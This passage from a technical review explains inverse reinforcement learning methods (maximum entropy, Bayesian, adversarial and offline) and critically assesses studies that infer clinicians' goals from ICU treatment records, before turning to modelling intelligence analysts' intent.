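We can try one round on the original single decision, with equal numbers of patients in each group. The records show an average of 0.565 doses per patient and an average gain of 0.22. Suppose the researcher's first guess has the right weight on reaching the target but a penalty of 2.33 per dose instead of 1.34. The implied policy treats 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, which gives an average of 0.35 doses per patient and an average gain of 0.14. Both predictions are too low, so step 5 reduces the dose penalty and raises the weight on reaching the target above its correct value, which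 later rounds bring back down.

Another way to fit the weights is by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing those that make the recorded actions most probable. The quantity to maximise is

L(θ) = Σ ln π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all recorded decisions. For a linear reward, the slope of L turns out to be the difference between recorded and predicted totals, so step 5 also climbs the likelihood. Gleave and Toyer prove this for data that follow the assumed transition probabilities exactly, which a large dataset does approximately. The likelihood version also works for rewards that are not weighted sums, although the argument from maximum randomness then no longer applies.

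"Causal" in the method's name means that it counts only the randomness in the choices. Ziebart's first version, from 2008, also counted the randomness in how events turn out. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a traveller who can reach a reward of 1 by a safe route, or take a shortcut that gets there half the time and otherwise loses 100. The 2008 formula treats the lucky outcome as something the traveller can secure for a small fixed penalty, so it can predict that he will take the shortcut. Applied to a risky drug, it would predict that doctors gamble. To explain why they don't, the fitted reward function would have to include some other, fictitious dislike of the drug.

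### The same model in economics

Economists arrive at the same equations by assuming the opposite, that people make no mistakes. In a *dynamic discrete choice* model, each option has its ordinary reward plus a random shock that the decision-maker sees but the researcher does not. The decision-maker always picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, people choose each option exactly as often as the soft Bellman equations predict. Kang proves that the two models assign the same probability to every trajectory, so researchers cannot tell them apart from recorded behaviour, however much they collect.

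They could still lead to different advice. With weights of 4.67 and 1.34, the doctors in the single-decision example mildly prefer not to treat poor responders, yet they treat 40% of them. A decision aid should question those treatments if they are random lapses, but not if the doctor saw something in each patient that made treatment preferable.

The assumption of independent shocks is also hard to defend in a hospital. It implies that an unrecorded reason for withholding treatment at noon does not affect the decision at one o'clock, but a family's wish to limit treatment lasts for days. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say that researchers make it to keep the computation manageable.

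A 1993 method by the economists Hotz and Miller also avoids the repeated backward passes. It first estimates from the records how often people choose each action in each state. It then uses these frequencies to calculate the future feature totals that follow each action, which it does only once, and fits the weights with something close to an ordinary logistic regression. However, errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the weights. This could be serious in intensive care, where some combinations of readings and doses occur only a handful of times.

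### Keeping track of uncertainty

Each procedure so far produces a single set of weights, which can look more certain than it is. If each group in the vasopressor example contained 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for B would be about 2.7 to 6.7. The value of a dose would be estimated more precisely, at between 0.22 and 0.35.

*Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, instead gives a probability to every candidate reward function. It starts with a *prior*, the probabilities before anyone looks at the data, and multiplies each by the *likelihood*, the probability of the recorded actions under that reward function. The result, after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, is the *posterior*:

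p(r | data) ∝ p(data | r) · p(r)

The likelihood usually comes from Boltzmann rationality. The prior can express outside knowledge, such as the fact that doctors do not value a dose for its own sake.

Suppose a new consultant gives a weight of 4.67 to reaching the target and a weight of either 1.34 or 2.33 to avoiding a dose, with the two values equally likely at first. She would treat a poor responder with 40% probability under the lower weight and 20% under the higher one. Observing her treat one poor responder therefore raises the probability of the lower weight from 50% to 67%, and observing her treat a second raises it to 80%.

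An aid can use these probabilities to be cautious. Treating a patient whose gain would be 0.35 is worthwhile if the lower weight is right, but not if the higher one is. With the probabilities at 67% and 33%, the aid could present both options instead of recommending one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to automated policies, selecting those that perform well even under the less favourable reward functions consistent with the data.

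The posterior can also help choose the next observation. Bajgar and colleagues let their algorithm pick the situation in which the expert demonstrates next, to reduce uncertainty as much as possible. A hospital cannot pick its patients this way, but an aid could put a hypothetical case to the consultant. A patient with a gain of 0.9 would be a poor choice, because the consultant would probably treat under either weight (95% or 87% of the time). With a gain of 0.35, the probabilities are 57% and 33%, so the consultant's answer would be more informative.

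Ramachandran and Amir's method requires a lot of computation because it draws thousands of candidate reward functions at random and has to solve the whole decision problem for each. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sampling with two neural networks, one for the distribution of rewards and one for the values Q, and trained them on real medical records. But their method keeps only a single estimate of Q, and Bajgar and colleagues argue that it therefore greatly understates the uncertainty about the reward.

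Bajgar and colleagues estimate a distribution over the Q values and then calculate the rewards from it. This is much easier than calculating Q values from rewards, because subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q gives the reward in one step. They tested the method on grid mazes, a lunar lander, simulated driving and two Atari games, but not on clinical data. They also recommend training on some situations outside the expert's demonstrations, since knowing the uncertainty matters most there. To do this, a hospital would need records of patients whom the consultant did not treat.

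A posterior measures uncertainty about the reward function assuming the choice model is right, so it can be narrow and still wrong if the doctors were following a protocol they disagreed with.

### Adversarial methods

For problems too large to solve step by step, *adversarial IRL* trains two neural networks against each other. The generator is a policy that produces behaviour, and the discriminator classifies behaviour as the generator's or the expert's. The discriminator's outputs serve as rewards for training the generator, and training ends when the discriminator can do no better than chance.

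The first such method, which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, imitates well but does not produce a usable reward function. What its discriminator learns depends on how the environment responds to actions, so it stops being valid when the environment changes. In 2018 Fu and colleagues therefore split the discriminator's score into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + β·h(s′) − h(s)

The term g is meant to capture the reward itself, and h the future reward expected from a state. Rawat and Rust describe their test on a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. The policy from the older method failed completely, but the robot learned to crawl using the reward function from the new one.

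The proof that g recovers the true reward requires that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the reward depends only on the state. Neither condition holds in the vasopressor example, because the drug works only some of the time and each dose itself lowers the reward.

### Learning from records alone

The forward pass needs transition probabilities, and adversarial methods need to test many policies in turn. An engineer can let a simulated robot fail thousands of times, but a hospital cannot test half-trained dosing policies on patients, and the available simulators of illness are too crude to use instead. Chan and van der Schaar therefore consider methods that depend on extensive interaction unsuitable for healthcare. Medicine needs *offline* methods, which learn from a fixed set of records.

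*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019), an early attempt, trains a neural network to predict future feature totals from the records and starts from a policy that imitates the experts. According to *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021), such predictions are reliable only for policies similar to the experts' own. This limits IRL, which has to estimate what would have happened if the doctors had acted differently.

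Chang and colleagues instead use the records to build a model of how patients respond to treatment. Because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, a naive model could learn that treatment makes people worse. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues weight each decision by the overall probability of the treatment divided by that patient's probability of receiving it. A treated patient who seemed unlikely to get the treatment therefore counts for more than one who was almost certain to. The correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

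Because small errors build up over a long simulation, the researchers predict only one step ahead. They use the recorded outcome whenever the simulated action matches the real one, and give simulated data half the weight of real data when training the policy. They also keep the policy close to the doctors' recorded behaviour early in training. Without this last step, the policy matched 13% of the doctors' actions instead of 75%.

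Other methods do without a model of the patient. Benac and colleagues fit the shared reward function in their missing-information study by minimising

−Σ ln π(a | s) + λ · Σ gap[ Q(s, a), r(s, a) + β·V(s′) ]

The first part rewards a good match with the recorded actions. The second penalises any disagreement with the soft Bellman equations, using the next state the hospital recorded. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

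Using recorded outcomes introduces an error. The soft Bellman equations use the average over everything that might have happened after a dose, but the record shows only what did happen. Suppose half the patients recover and half do not. Even a perfect estimate of the average will be too low for every patient who recovered and too high for every patient who did not. Kang shows, as do Rawat and Rust, that a penalty based on the squares of these gaps includes the natural spread of outcomes as well as the real error. The algorithm can then reduce the penalty by making recovery and deterioration look more alike in value than they are to the doctors.

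GLADIUS, a method from *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), corrects for this. It trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state, uses that prediction to estimate the spread, and subtracts the spread from the penalty. It also needs the reward of one action to be known in advance, as in the vasopressor example, where the reward for withholding the drug was set to zero.

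None of these methods can make up for treatments that are missing from the records. Those that skip the patient model also assume that doctors expect the outcomes that the records show, so a doctor who overestimates a drug's effects will appear to value them more than she does.

Sometimes a much simpler approach is enough. Jarrett and colleagues point out that doctors and researchers often describe dementia, cystic fibrosis and some other diseases as having a few stages. With two to four states and plenty of patients, a researcher could estimate the transition probabilities by counting and follow the six steps directly.

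### Linear, additive and neural rewards

With any fitting method, the researcher has to choose the form of the reward function. A *linear* reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It needs relatively little data, and a clinician can read the trade-offs from the ratios of the weights. But doctors want many readings to stay within a range, and under a linear reward, a higher mean arterial pressure is either always better or always worse. The researcher can add a feature such as "pressure between 65 and 100", but this means choosing in advance the range that they wanted to infer from the doctors' behaviour.

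An *additive* reward gives each reading its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

r = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

A clinician can look at each curve on a graph and see where the reward peaks. A reward function represented by a neural network can take almost any shape, including ones in which the effect of one reading depends on another, but it is hard to interpret.

Chang and colleagues compared all three in a sepsis simulator with four vital signs, three on-or-off treatments, and 1,440 states. They wrote two versions of the true reward, one as a sum of curves and the other as a weighted sum. They then generated 5,000 trajectories from the best possible policy and tried to recover the reward from them. The table shows the average true reward the learned policies earned.

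| Form of the learned reward | True reward is additive | True reward is linear |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −6.45 | 1.70 |
| Additive | −0.89 | 1.68 |
| Neural | −0.95 | 1.69 |
| Best possible policy | −0.88 | 1.71 |

The linear form failed badly when the true reward was nonlinear, and the additive form's extra flexibility made results barely worse when the true reward was linear. The conditions were favourable because the algorithm had an exact model of how the simulated patients would respond to treatment. The additive form also had an advantage in the first version, where it matched the true reward.

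The linear form's errors are harder to spot in real records. Using 9,404 intensive-care stays, Chang and colleagues found that the linear and additive versions matched the doctors' actions equally often, about 75% of the time. Yet the linear version gave higher rewards to high lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and to low consciousness. The researchers think that when a straight line cannot fit one reading, the algorithm compensates by reversing the signs of the weights on correlated readings. The additive curves were mostly sensible but had some faults, such as a high reward for a systolic pressure of around 200.

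Flexible rewards carry a different risk. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability, r(s, a) = ln π(a | s), always reproduces the behaviour perfectly. In the vasopressor example, treating a patient in the first group would then have a reward of ln 0.73 and withholding treatment a reward of ln 0.27. These rewards only restate what the doctors did, and would not help predict their choices about a drug with different effects. A neural network that takes the state and the action as inputs can learn exactly this reward. Chang and colleagues make that harder by basing the reward on the patient's predicted next state. This is also closer to how doctors think, since they give a vasopressor to raise blood pressure.

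The amount of data matters too. The Google Maps model has 360 million parameters, which its developers could fit because they had so many recorded trips. With a few thousand hospital stays, an additive reward is usually safer, but it rules out some goals that doctors have. For example, most of the Edinburgh consultants would consider a higher target for patients with chronic high blood pressure. An additive reward has one curve for blood pressure and a separate term for medical history, so the best pressure is the same for every patient. To represent the consultants' view, the researcher would have to add a term that depends on both blood pressure and medical history.

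## What clinicians' treatment records have revealed about their goals

Researchers have inferred doctors' goals from the records of patients on ventilators and patients with low blood pressure or sepsis. Many of the inferred goals sound sensible, such as keeping vital signs stable and giving no more of a drug than the patient needs, but there is little evidence that doctors hold them. One team compared its reward functions with clinical guidelines, and another asked clinicians to check the scores it learned from. Most of the other results depend on how well a model predicts recorded treatments, but very different goals can predict the same treatments.

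### Ventilators and sedation

Yu and colleagues studied when intensive-care doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. They used 707 MIMIC admissions of patients on the sedative propofol, 566 for fitting the model and 141 for testing it. Every ten minutes the model chooses whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four propofol levels to give, so there are eight possible actions. When their first IRL method failed to converge, they switched to Bayesian IRL, which arrived at these weights:

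| What the weight applies to | Weight |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within range | 0.26 |
| Sharp changes in vital signs (penalty) | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Being off the ventilator when oxygen readings or ventilator settings are out of range (penalty) | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
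| Going back on the ventilator (penalty) | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs in range and limiting time on the ventilator. The second conclusion depends on the sign of the term for ventilator time, which their text describes as a penalty but their formula adds to the reward.

The test results fit the formula better. For comparison, the researchers trained policies on random weights, including one with 0.07 for time on the ventilator and 0.19 for time off it. This policy matched 46% of the doctors' ventilator decisions, while the policy trained on the inferred weights matched 99.7%. If time on the ventilator were a cost, we would expect the two policies to behave similarly, because both would try to get patients off quickly. If the formula is right, the largest weight means that doctors preferred to keep patients on the ventilator.

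The match with doctors' behaviour is also weak evidence for the other weights. The inferred weights reproduced 53.9% of the doctors' combined decisions about ventilation and sedation, but seven equal weights reproduced 53.5%. For ventilation alone, a rule of never changing anything could match the 99.7% result. The average test stay has more than 1,000 ten-minute steps, so if a patient goes on or off the ventilator twice, that rule would be right 99.8% of the time.

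Yu and colleagues also found that their policy relied mostly on age, heart rate and breathing rate, and inferred that doctors pay more attention to physiological stability than to oxygen readings. However, the policy with equal weights relied on the same three variables, so this pattern is weak evidence about the doctors' priorities.

The researchers then divided the test patients by how their treatment went. They classed care as expert if the patient needed a breathing tube only once and passed the trials of breathing without help. The model matched 44.5% of sedation decisions in these cases, but 63.4% in patients who needed the tube more than once. The model was meant to capture expert goals, yet it fitted best where the researchers considered the care inexpert. The labels may also reflect the patients' condition more than the doctors' skill, since a patient with badly damaged lungs can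 need the tube again after excellent care.

### Rewards for "what if" outcomes

In 2020, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez applied adversarial IRL to doctors' use of vasopressors and fluids for low blood pressure. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, describe the aim of that work as a more robust reward function that would help explain these treatments. Low blood pressure suits IRL because the goals of treatment conflict. In an example from *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024), a doctor may want to raise the pressure but also to keep fluid from building up in the lungs.

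To weigh goals like these, a doctor has to consider what would happen under each treatment, including the ones she rejects. The records show only what happened under the treatment she chose. In *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) therefore estimate the missing outcomes first and define the reward in terms of them. Their example is a cancer doctor who cares about tumour volume U and side effects Z. For a patient with history h, the reward for action a is

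R(h, a) = w_U · E[U after a | h] + w_Z · E[Z after a | h]

where E is the expected value at the next step. Both weights are negative, because the doctor wants less of each.

Suppose treatment would leave a patient with a tumour volume of 4 and a side-effect score of 3, while waiting would leave her with 6 and 1. A doctor with weights of −0.6 on volume and −0.4 on side effects scores treatment at −3.6 and waiting at −4.0, so she treats. A doctor with the weights reversed scores them at −3.4 and −3.0, so he waits. Bica and colleagues would say that the first doctor treats more aggressively. Weights can be compared in this way between doctors whose patients are measured in the same units. Comparing one doctor's weight on volume with the same doctor's weight on side effects is less reliable, because measuring the tumour in different units would change the weight on volume.

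The history h includes earlier readings and treatments, so the model can distinguish a patient whose tumour is growing from one whose tumour is shrinking, even if the tumours are now the same size. Doctors also use this history to decide whom to treat, and sicker patients usually get more treatment. Bica and colleagues correct for this imbalance with existing statistical methods, which either reweight the patients or describe them so that the treated and untreated groups are comparable.

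Besides complete records, the correction requires every treatment to have some chance of being chosen at every step. If a hospital's doctors give antibiotics to every patient in septic shock, its records can't show what would happen without the drugs.

Once they have the estimated outcomes, Bica and colleagues look for weights under which the best policy leads to about the same long-run totals of U and Z as the doctors' own decisions. They calculate the totals for a candidate policy one step at a time:

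μ(h, a) = φ(h, a) + β · E[μ(h′, a′)]

Here φ contains the predicted outcomes of the present action, β is the discount factor, and μ is the sum of the predicted outcomes from now on. The next history h′ and action a′ follow from the candidate policy, so no one has to try that policy on patients. The weights describe the trade-offs that doctors make in effect, and the researchers do not assume that doctors do these calculations in their heads.

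The clearest outside check on "what if" rewards comes from *Extracting Clinician's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2022), a later version of their intensive-care study. They report that their additive reward agreed with several treatment guidelines, while the linear reward common in earlier work often contradicted them. In the earlier version, both rewards had matched doctors' actions equally often, so predictive accuracy alone could not have distinguished them.

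Even when an inferred goal matches a guideline, the doctor's own goal remains uncertain. The inferred reward curve would look much the same for a doctor who accepts the standard blood pressure target of 65 by default and for one who believes it is best for the patient. Checking inferred goals against guidelines would also count a correctly inferred goal as an error when a doctor has good reasons to depart from the guideline.

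### Removing the decisions that peers would not have made

If many doctors make the same mistake, IRL will treat it as a goal. Bovenzi and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing the most unusual care before inferring the final reward. They used the MIMIC records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and grouped the patients' readings into 200 states for each condition. The possible actions for low blood pressure were no treatment, vasopressors, a rapid dose of adrenaline, or both. Those for sepsis were no treatment, ventilation, steroids, antibiotics and drugs that act on the circulation.

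The method has four steps:

1. Fit a reward function to all the trajectories with maximum-entropy IRL. Each state receives a reward between −1 and 1.
2. For every recorded decision, compare the expected reward of the next state under the treatment the doctor gave with the expected reward under the best available treatment. The difference is the decision's shortfall.
3. Average the shortfalls over each trajectory and remove the half of the trajectories with the highest averages.
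4. Fit a new reward function to the rest.

For example, a patient whose three decisions had shortfalls of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 has an average shortfall of 0.2. The researchers remove whole trajectories because they expect one with a few recognisably poor decisions to contain others that the method missed. Because the shortfall covers only the next step, a treatment that makes a patient briefly worse before a lasting improvement also counts as poor.

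For low blood pressure, the 25 states with the highest rewards had an average arterial pressure of about 69 mmHg and a lactate level just under 2. Pruning hardly changed these states, but it changed the lowest-reward states more. Their average level of AST, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, rose from 858 to 2,067 units per litre. The new reward function therefore penalises signs of severe liver damage more heavily, which is a plausible goal.

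The sepsis results are less convincing. The states were based on only five measurements: heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. After pruning, patients in all 25 highest-reward states were breathing pure oxygen. Room air is 21% oxygen, and doctors give pure oxygen to patients who would otherwise not get enough. They would want to reduce it as soon as it was safe, so this reward function is unlikely to describe their goals.

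Bovenzi and colleagues also checked whether the trajectories they ranked lowest ended badly. These tended to end in states with lower rewards, but the rankings and rewards came from the same records and the same kind of model. Hospital deaths were a more independent test, and the researchers found no link between deaths and pruning for either low blood pressure (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51). They note that death is a crude measure of care and suggest looking at length of stay or the return of normal vital signs instead.

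The main objection to the method is that most doctors can be wrong, and a doctor who disagrees with them may have understood the patient better. For example, a consultant might raise the pressure to 72 in a patient with chronic high blood pressure. Medical history is not among the 14 measurements used for low blood pressure, so her patient's measurements resemble those of many patients whose doctors left the dose alone. If the algorithm removes her decisions, the second fit will indicate more strongly that doctors do not want a pressure of 72. The researchers also fix in advance the share of trajectories to remove, so they would discard half the patients' records even in a hospital where every decision was correct.

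The usual treatment is sometimes a poor choice. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) cites a survey in which American physicians estimated that about a fifth of medical care is unnecessary, and a study of sepsis that linked unnecessarily broad antibiotics to a 22% increase in mortality. If most doctors on a ward prescribe such antibiotics, pruning could remove the records of a colleague who chooses a narrower drug.

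Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clear consensus, and that a poor first fit could lead them to remove examples of good care. They suggest repeating the first fit from several random starting points and removing only the trajectories that rank near the bottom every time. This would protect against an unstable fit but not against a mistake that most doctors share. Researchers need separate evidence of skill, as in some studies of radiologists, to tell a mistaken minority from a skilled one. A hospital could still use the rankings to select cases for review, as long as the reviewers read the notes before deciding who was right.

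### Differences between groups of patients

Bovenzi and colleagues also asked whether some groups of patients receive care further from the consensus. For each patient, they calculated the average shortfall between the treatment given and the best treatment under the pruned reward function. Among patients treated for low blood pressure, the shortfall was 0.0098 larger for Black patients than for White patients (p = 0.026). It was 0.0111 larger for patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, than for those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. It was also 0.012 to 0.016 larger for single patients than for married, divorced or widowed patients.

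The researchers found no such differences in sepsis, and suggest that its clearer treatment guidelines leave less room for bias. However, the paper's introduction reports the difference between Black and White patients for sepsis, while the results and discussion report it for low blood pressure. The researchers also suggest that married patients may benefit from having someone to speak up for them, although age could explain part of the difference.

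The differences are small. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.01 is half a percent of the range, and nobody has shown what it means for a patient's health. The consensus also comes mostly from the care of White patients. Of the 4,488 patients with low blood pressure, 3,843 were White and 349 were Black. If more of the Black patients had chronic high blood pressure, and their doctors aimed for higher readings for that reason, the model would record good individual care as a shortfall. Doctors neglecting some patients could produce the same numbers, and the inferred reward does not show which explanation is right.

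Jeong and colleagues proposed a more direct comparison for sepsis. They would train a model on how doctors treat one group, such as men, and apply it to the records of another, such as women. The model would estimate what treatment each woman would have received if doctors had treated her like a man with the same readings. The researchers prepared records of 9,306 intensive-care stays from MIMIC and 54,594 patients from a network of 12 New England hospitals.

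Jeong and colleagues left the measured comparison between groups, and the results of IRL, to future work. They did report that a model that copied doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In plots of average doses, women generally received less vasopressor than men, while fluid doses were similar for most of the stay. The plots do not adjust for how ill the patients were.

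Even a completed comparison of this kind would show a difference in treatment, which need not reflect a difference in goals. If women needed less of a drug than men to reach the same blood pressure, a doctor with the same goals for everyone would give women less. To find a difference in goals, researchers would have to estimate how each group responds to treatment and then fit a separate reward function to each.

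### Weighting the decisions that matter most

Removing a whole trajectory discards its good decisions along with the bad ones. Islam's method, CCHAL, instead gives each decision its own weight when learning how doctors try to prevent septic shock. Islam tested it on 3,726 hospital visits from the Christiana Care health system, 5,110 from the Mayo Clinic and 8,188 from MIMIC. In each set, half the patients had septic shock. The state consists of 14 vital signs and laboratory results.

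Islam's method labels treatment decisions as expert if the patient avoided shock and non-expert if the patient went into shock. It then calculates two numbers for each decision.

The first estimates how much the decision contributed to the outcome. A statistical model spreads each patient's outcome score over all the decisions in the visit, assuming that similar treatments for patients in similar states deserve similar credit. A treatment that doctors often gave in successful visits therefore gets a high score, whether they gave it early or late.

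The second number measures how differently doctors acted in the two groups. For each moment, the algorithm finds the 15 most similar moments among patients who avoided shock and the 15 most similar among those who did not. It compares only patients who started with the same level of risk. For example, if doctors had two possible actions and treated in 12 of the 15 moments in the first group but 3 of the 15 in the second, the score would be about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, before a final rescaling. If they treated in 12 of 15 in both groups, the score would be zero, because the decision does not separate good outcomes from bad ones.

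CCHAL multiplies the two numbers, so a decision has the most influence when it seems to have helped the patient and care in the two groups differed. It learns to predict treatment using data only from patients who avoided shock. It then uses both groups to fit a reward function that gives higher total rewards to visits without shock.

Islam tested the method by predicting treatment decisions in visits that were not in its training data. The table shows the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. THEMES is an earlier method that ranks whole visits instead of individual decisions.

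| Records | THEMES | CCHAL without the comparison of expert and non-expert actions | Full CCHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.670 |
| Christiana Care | 0.614 | 0.649 | 0.693 |
| MIMIC | 0.935 | 0.862 | 0.934 |

The full method did best at two of the three sites and tied with THEMES on MIMIC. Islam attributes the tie to everyone in MIMIC already being in intensive care, which left few routine decisions to contrast with the critical ones. That would explain why the comparison adds little, but not why CCHAL without the comparison does much worse than THEMES. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In another chapter of the dissertation, THEMES scores 0.725 on Christiana Care's records, higher than CCHAL's 0.693. The two chapters may not have used the same training data, but the gap between the chapters' results is larger than the gain from the new method.

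In that other chapter, Islam also trained THEMES on all the patients instead of only those with good outcomes. Its score fell from 0.725 to 0.679 at Christiana Care but rose from 0.845 to 0.858 on MIMIC. Keeping all the visits but ranking them by quality raised the MIMIC score further, to 0.874. With enough records, then, imperfect care can still help a model predict what doctors do.

The outcome labels are an imperfect guide to expertise because some patients go into shock despite excellent care. The definition of shock also depends partly on treatment, since a patient with the relevant diagnosis codes counts as having had septic shock if doctors gave any vasopressor. A doctor who starts the drug promptly can therefore move her own patient into the non-expert group. At Christiana Care and the Mayo Clinic, about 80% of the measurements were missing at any given time, and Islam filled the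 gaps with earlier values or averages, so two moments that are similar in the algorithm's data may have looked quite different at the bedside.

Islam illustrates CCHAL with one patient at Christiana Care whose doctor first gave treatment about eight hours after arrival. CCHAL would have started treatment after 65 minutes, which Islam interprets as a prompt response to abnormal vital signs. However, CCHAL is supposed to learn from what doctors do, and its timing here differed from the doctor's by about seven hours. The example cannot show whether earlier treatment would have helped this patient or added to the unnecessary care that Islam warns about.

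CCHAL also reveals less about goals than the older studies do. Its reward function scores combinations of patient groups and treatment patterns that the algorithm itself identified, so a consultant could not tell from it how much her colleagues care about the kidneys compared with the heart.

### Learning the objective from discharge summaries

Doctors also write about how a patient's treatment went, and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses these accounts in place of the assumption that they treated well. The researchers collected discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays in MIMIC. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5:

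- 1: a sudden or early death that different care might have prevented
- 2: death after a long or unavoidable decline
- 3: survival with severe lasting harm, or a move to end-of-life care
- 4: partial recovery
- 5: good recovery

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis.

The researchers then paired stays with different scores and fitted a reward function that gives the better stay a higher total. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two stays, the basic model gives the probability that the first is better as

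P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Each pair's weight is the difference between its two scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. A pair with scores of 5 and 3 and ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.44. A pair with scores of 5 and 4 and ratings of 0.5 each has a weight of 0.25.

Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.91 between the language model and the clinicians, and 0.92 among the clinicians. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 0.66 and 0.68 respectively. This is good evidence that the model applied the scale as a doctor would. But the clinicians did not check the reward function that the researchers derived from the scores.

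The reward function gives lower scores to higher doses of fluids and vasopressors for less severely ill patients. For the most severely ill, it scores moderate doses above minimal ones. Its correlation with death is slightly weaker than that of a hand-written reward based only on survival (−0.57 compared with −0.64). Its correlation with recovery, measured by where patients went after discharge on a scale from death or hospice to home, is stronger (0.59 compared with 0.41).

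These priorities come partly from the researchers, who wrote the five-point scale, though they sound like a doctor's. Under that scale, a move to end-of-life care strongly favours a score of 3. If a dying patient asks for comfort instead of further treatment and the doctor provides it, she has achieved her goal, yet the learned reward function penalises stays like this one. Discharge summaries could reveal such a goal, but only if the scale covered what the doctor and patient were trying to achieve.

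The researchers also trained a treatment policy on the new reward and compared its recommended doses with those doctors gave. Patients whose doses were further from the recommendations did worse. For each standard deviation of extra distance, they had 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week, and their shock took 7.8 hours longer to resolve. For a policy trained on survival alone, the figures were 0.62 days and 5.1 hours. The association with death was about the same for both policies. In records of 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, the policy trained on the new reward again had the stronger link with days free of organ support, at 0.59 compared with 0.52.

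The researchers describe these results as associations rather than effects of treatment. The associations could mislead because the policy recommends little treatment for many patients, while doctors give the highest doses to the sickest. Patients on high doses therefore receive treatment that differs more from the policy and are more likely to do badly, even if every dose was right. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start, but not for how their condition changed afterwards.

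A comparison with random recommendations supports this explanation. Doses have five levels, from 0 to 4, and a random recommendation is on average two levels away from a dose of 0 but only 1.2 levels away from a middle dose. Because most doses were low, the patients whose doses were furthest from the random recommendations would tend to be those who needed little treatment. In the MIMIC records, shock resolved 4.2 hours sooner for each standard deviation of extra distance. Random recommendations contain no medical knowledge, so the distance between a policy's doses and a doctor's can predict recovery simply because it reflects how ill the patient was.

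## Inferring an analyst's intent from searches, clicks and notes

Doctors who treat sepsis have broadly similar aims for most patients, even if they weigh them differently. An intelligence analyst often begins with a broad question and learns what she needs to find out as she reads, so within days she may have goals she couldn't have named at the start. She mostly searches and reads, which changes what she knows but not the situation she is studying. Islam learned from the patients who avoided septic shock, but researchers can't select successful investigations in the same way because an analyst's conclusions may go unconfirmed for years.

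All this makes IRL hard to apply, because it works best when people face similar situations repeatedly and a researcher can list in advance what those people might care about. Most researchers who study analysts have instead tried to identify what an analyst is working on or predict what she will do next.

### Goals, actions and commitment

Santos and colleagues define intent as goals, commitment and actions, and their intent model puts this definition into a form that software can compute. Every goal has a category, a kind of work such as searching for evidence, and a content, such as the claim that a country's leaders support a nuclear programme. The model holds this information in three linked networks.

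The *rationale network* represents why the analyst is doing something. When she runs a search or saves a passage, the software extracts the concepts in the text and adds a goal based on them. If the new goal shares a more general concept with older ones, the software adds a broader goal above them. For example, one analyst saved a passage about a grand ayatollah and searched for clerics who were debating policy, and the software linked both actions to a broader goal about the nuclear programme. Nobody had to list the possible goals beforehand, which helps when goals form during the work.

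The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Enabling a Collaborative Problem-Solving Framework Through User Intent Modeling* (2009), a longer account of the same project, adds beliefs and axioms to this network. Beliefs are conclusions the analyst has drawn from the material she has collected, while axioms are what she brought with her, such as her training or a bias. Two analysts might both search for signs of clerical opposition, one because of something she read that morning and the other because he was trained to look for splits in a leadership. The software adds a belief only when the analyst makes it explicit, for example in an annotation, so it would miss the beliefs of someone who takes few notes.

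The *foci network* contains the analyst's current goals and her commitment to each. Commitment is a weighted sum of frequency and recency. Frequency is the share of time slices so far in which the goal has occurred. Recency depends on the current slice t and the last slice tᵢ in which the goal was active:

recency = 1 − (t − tᵢ) / (t + 1)

This is probably the formula the researchers meant. The published version has a bracket in a different place, which would make recency negative for any goal idle for more than one slice.

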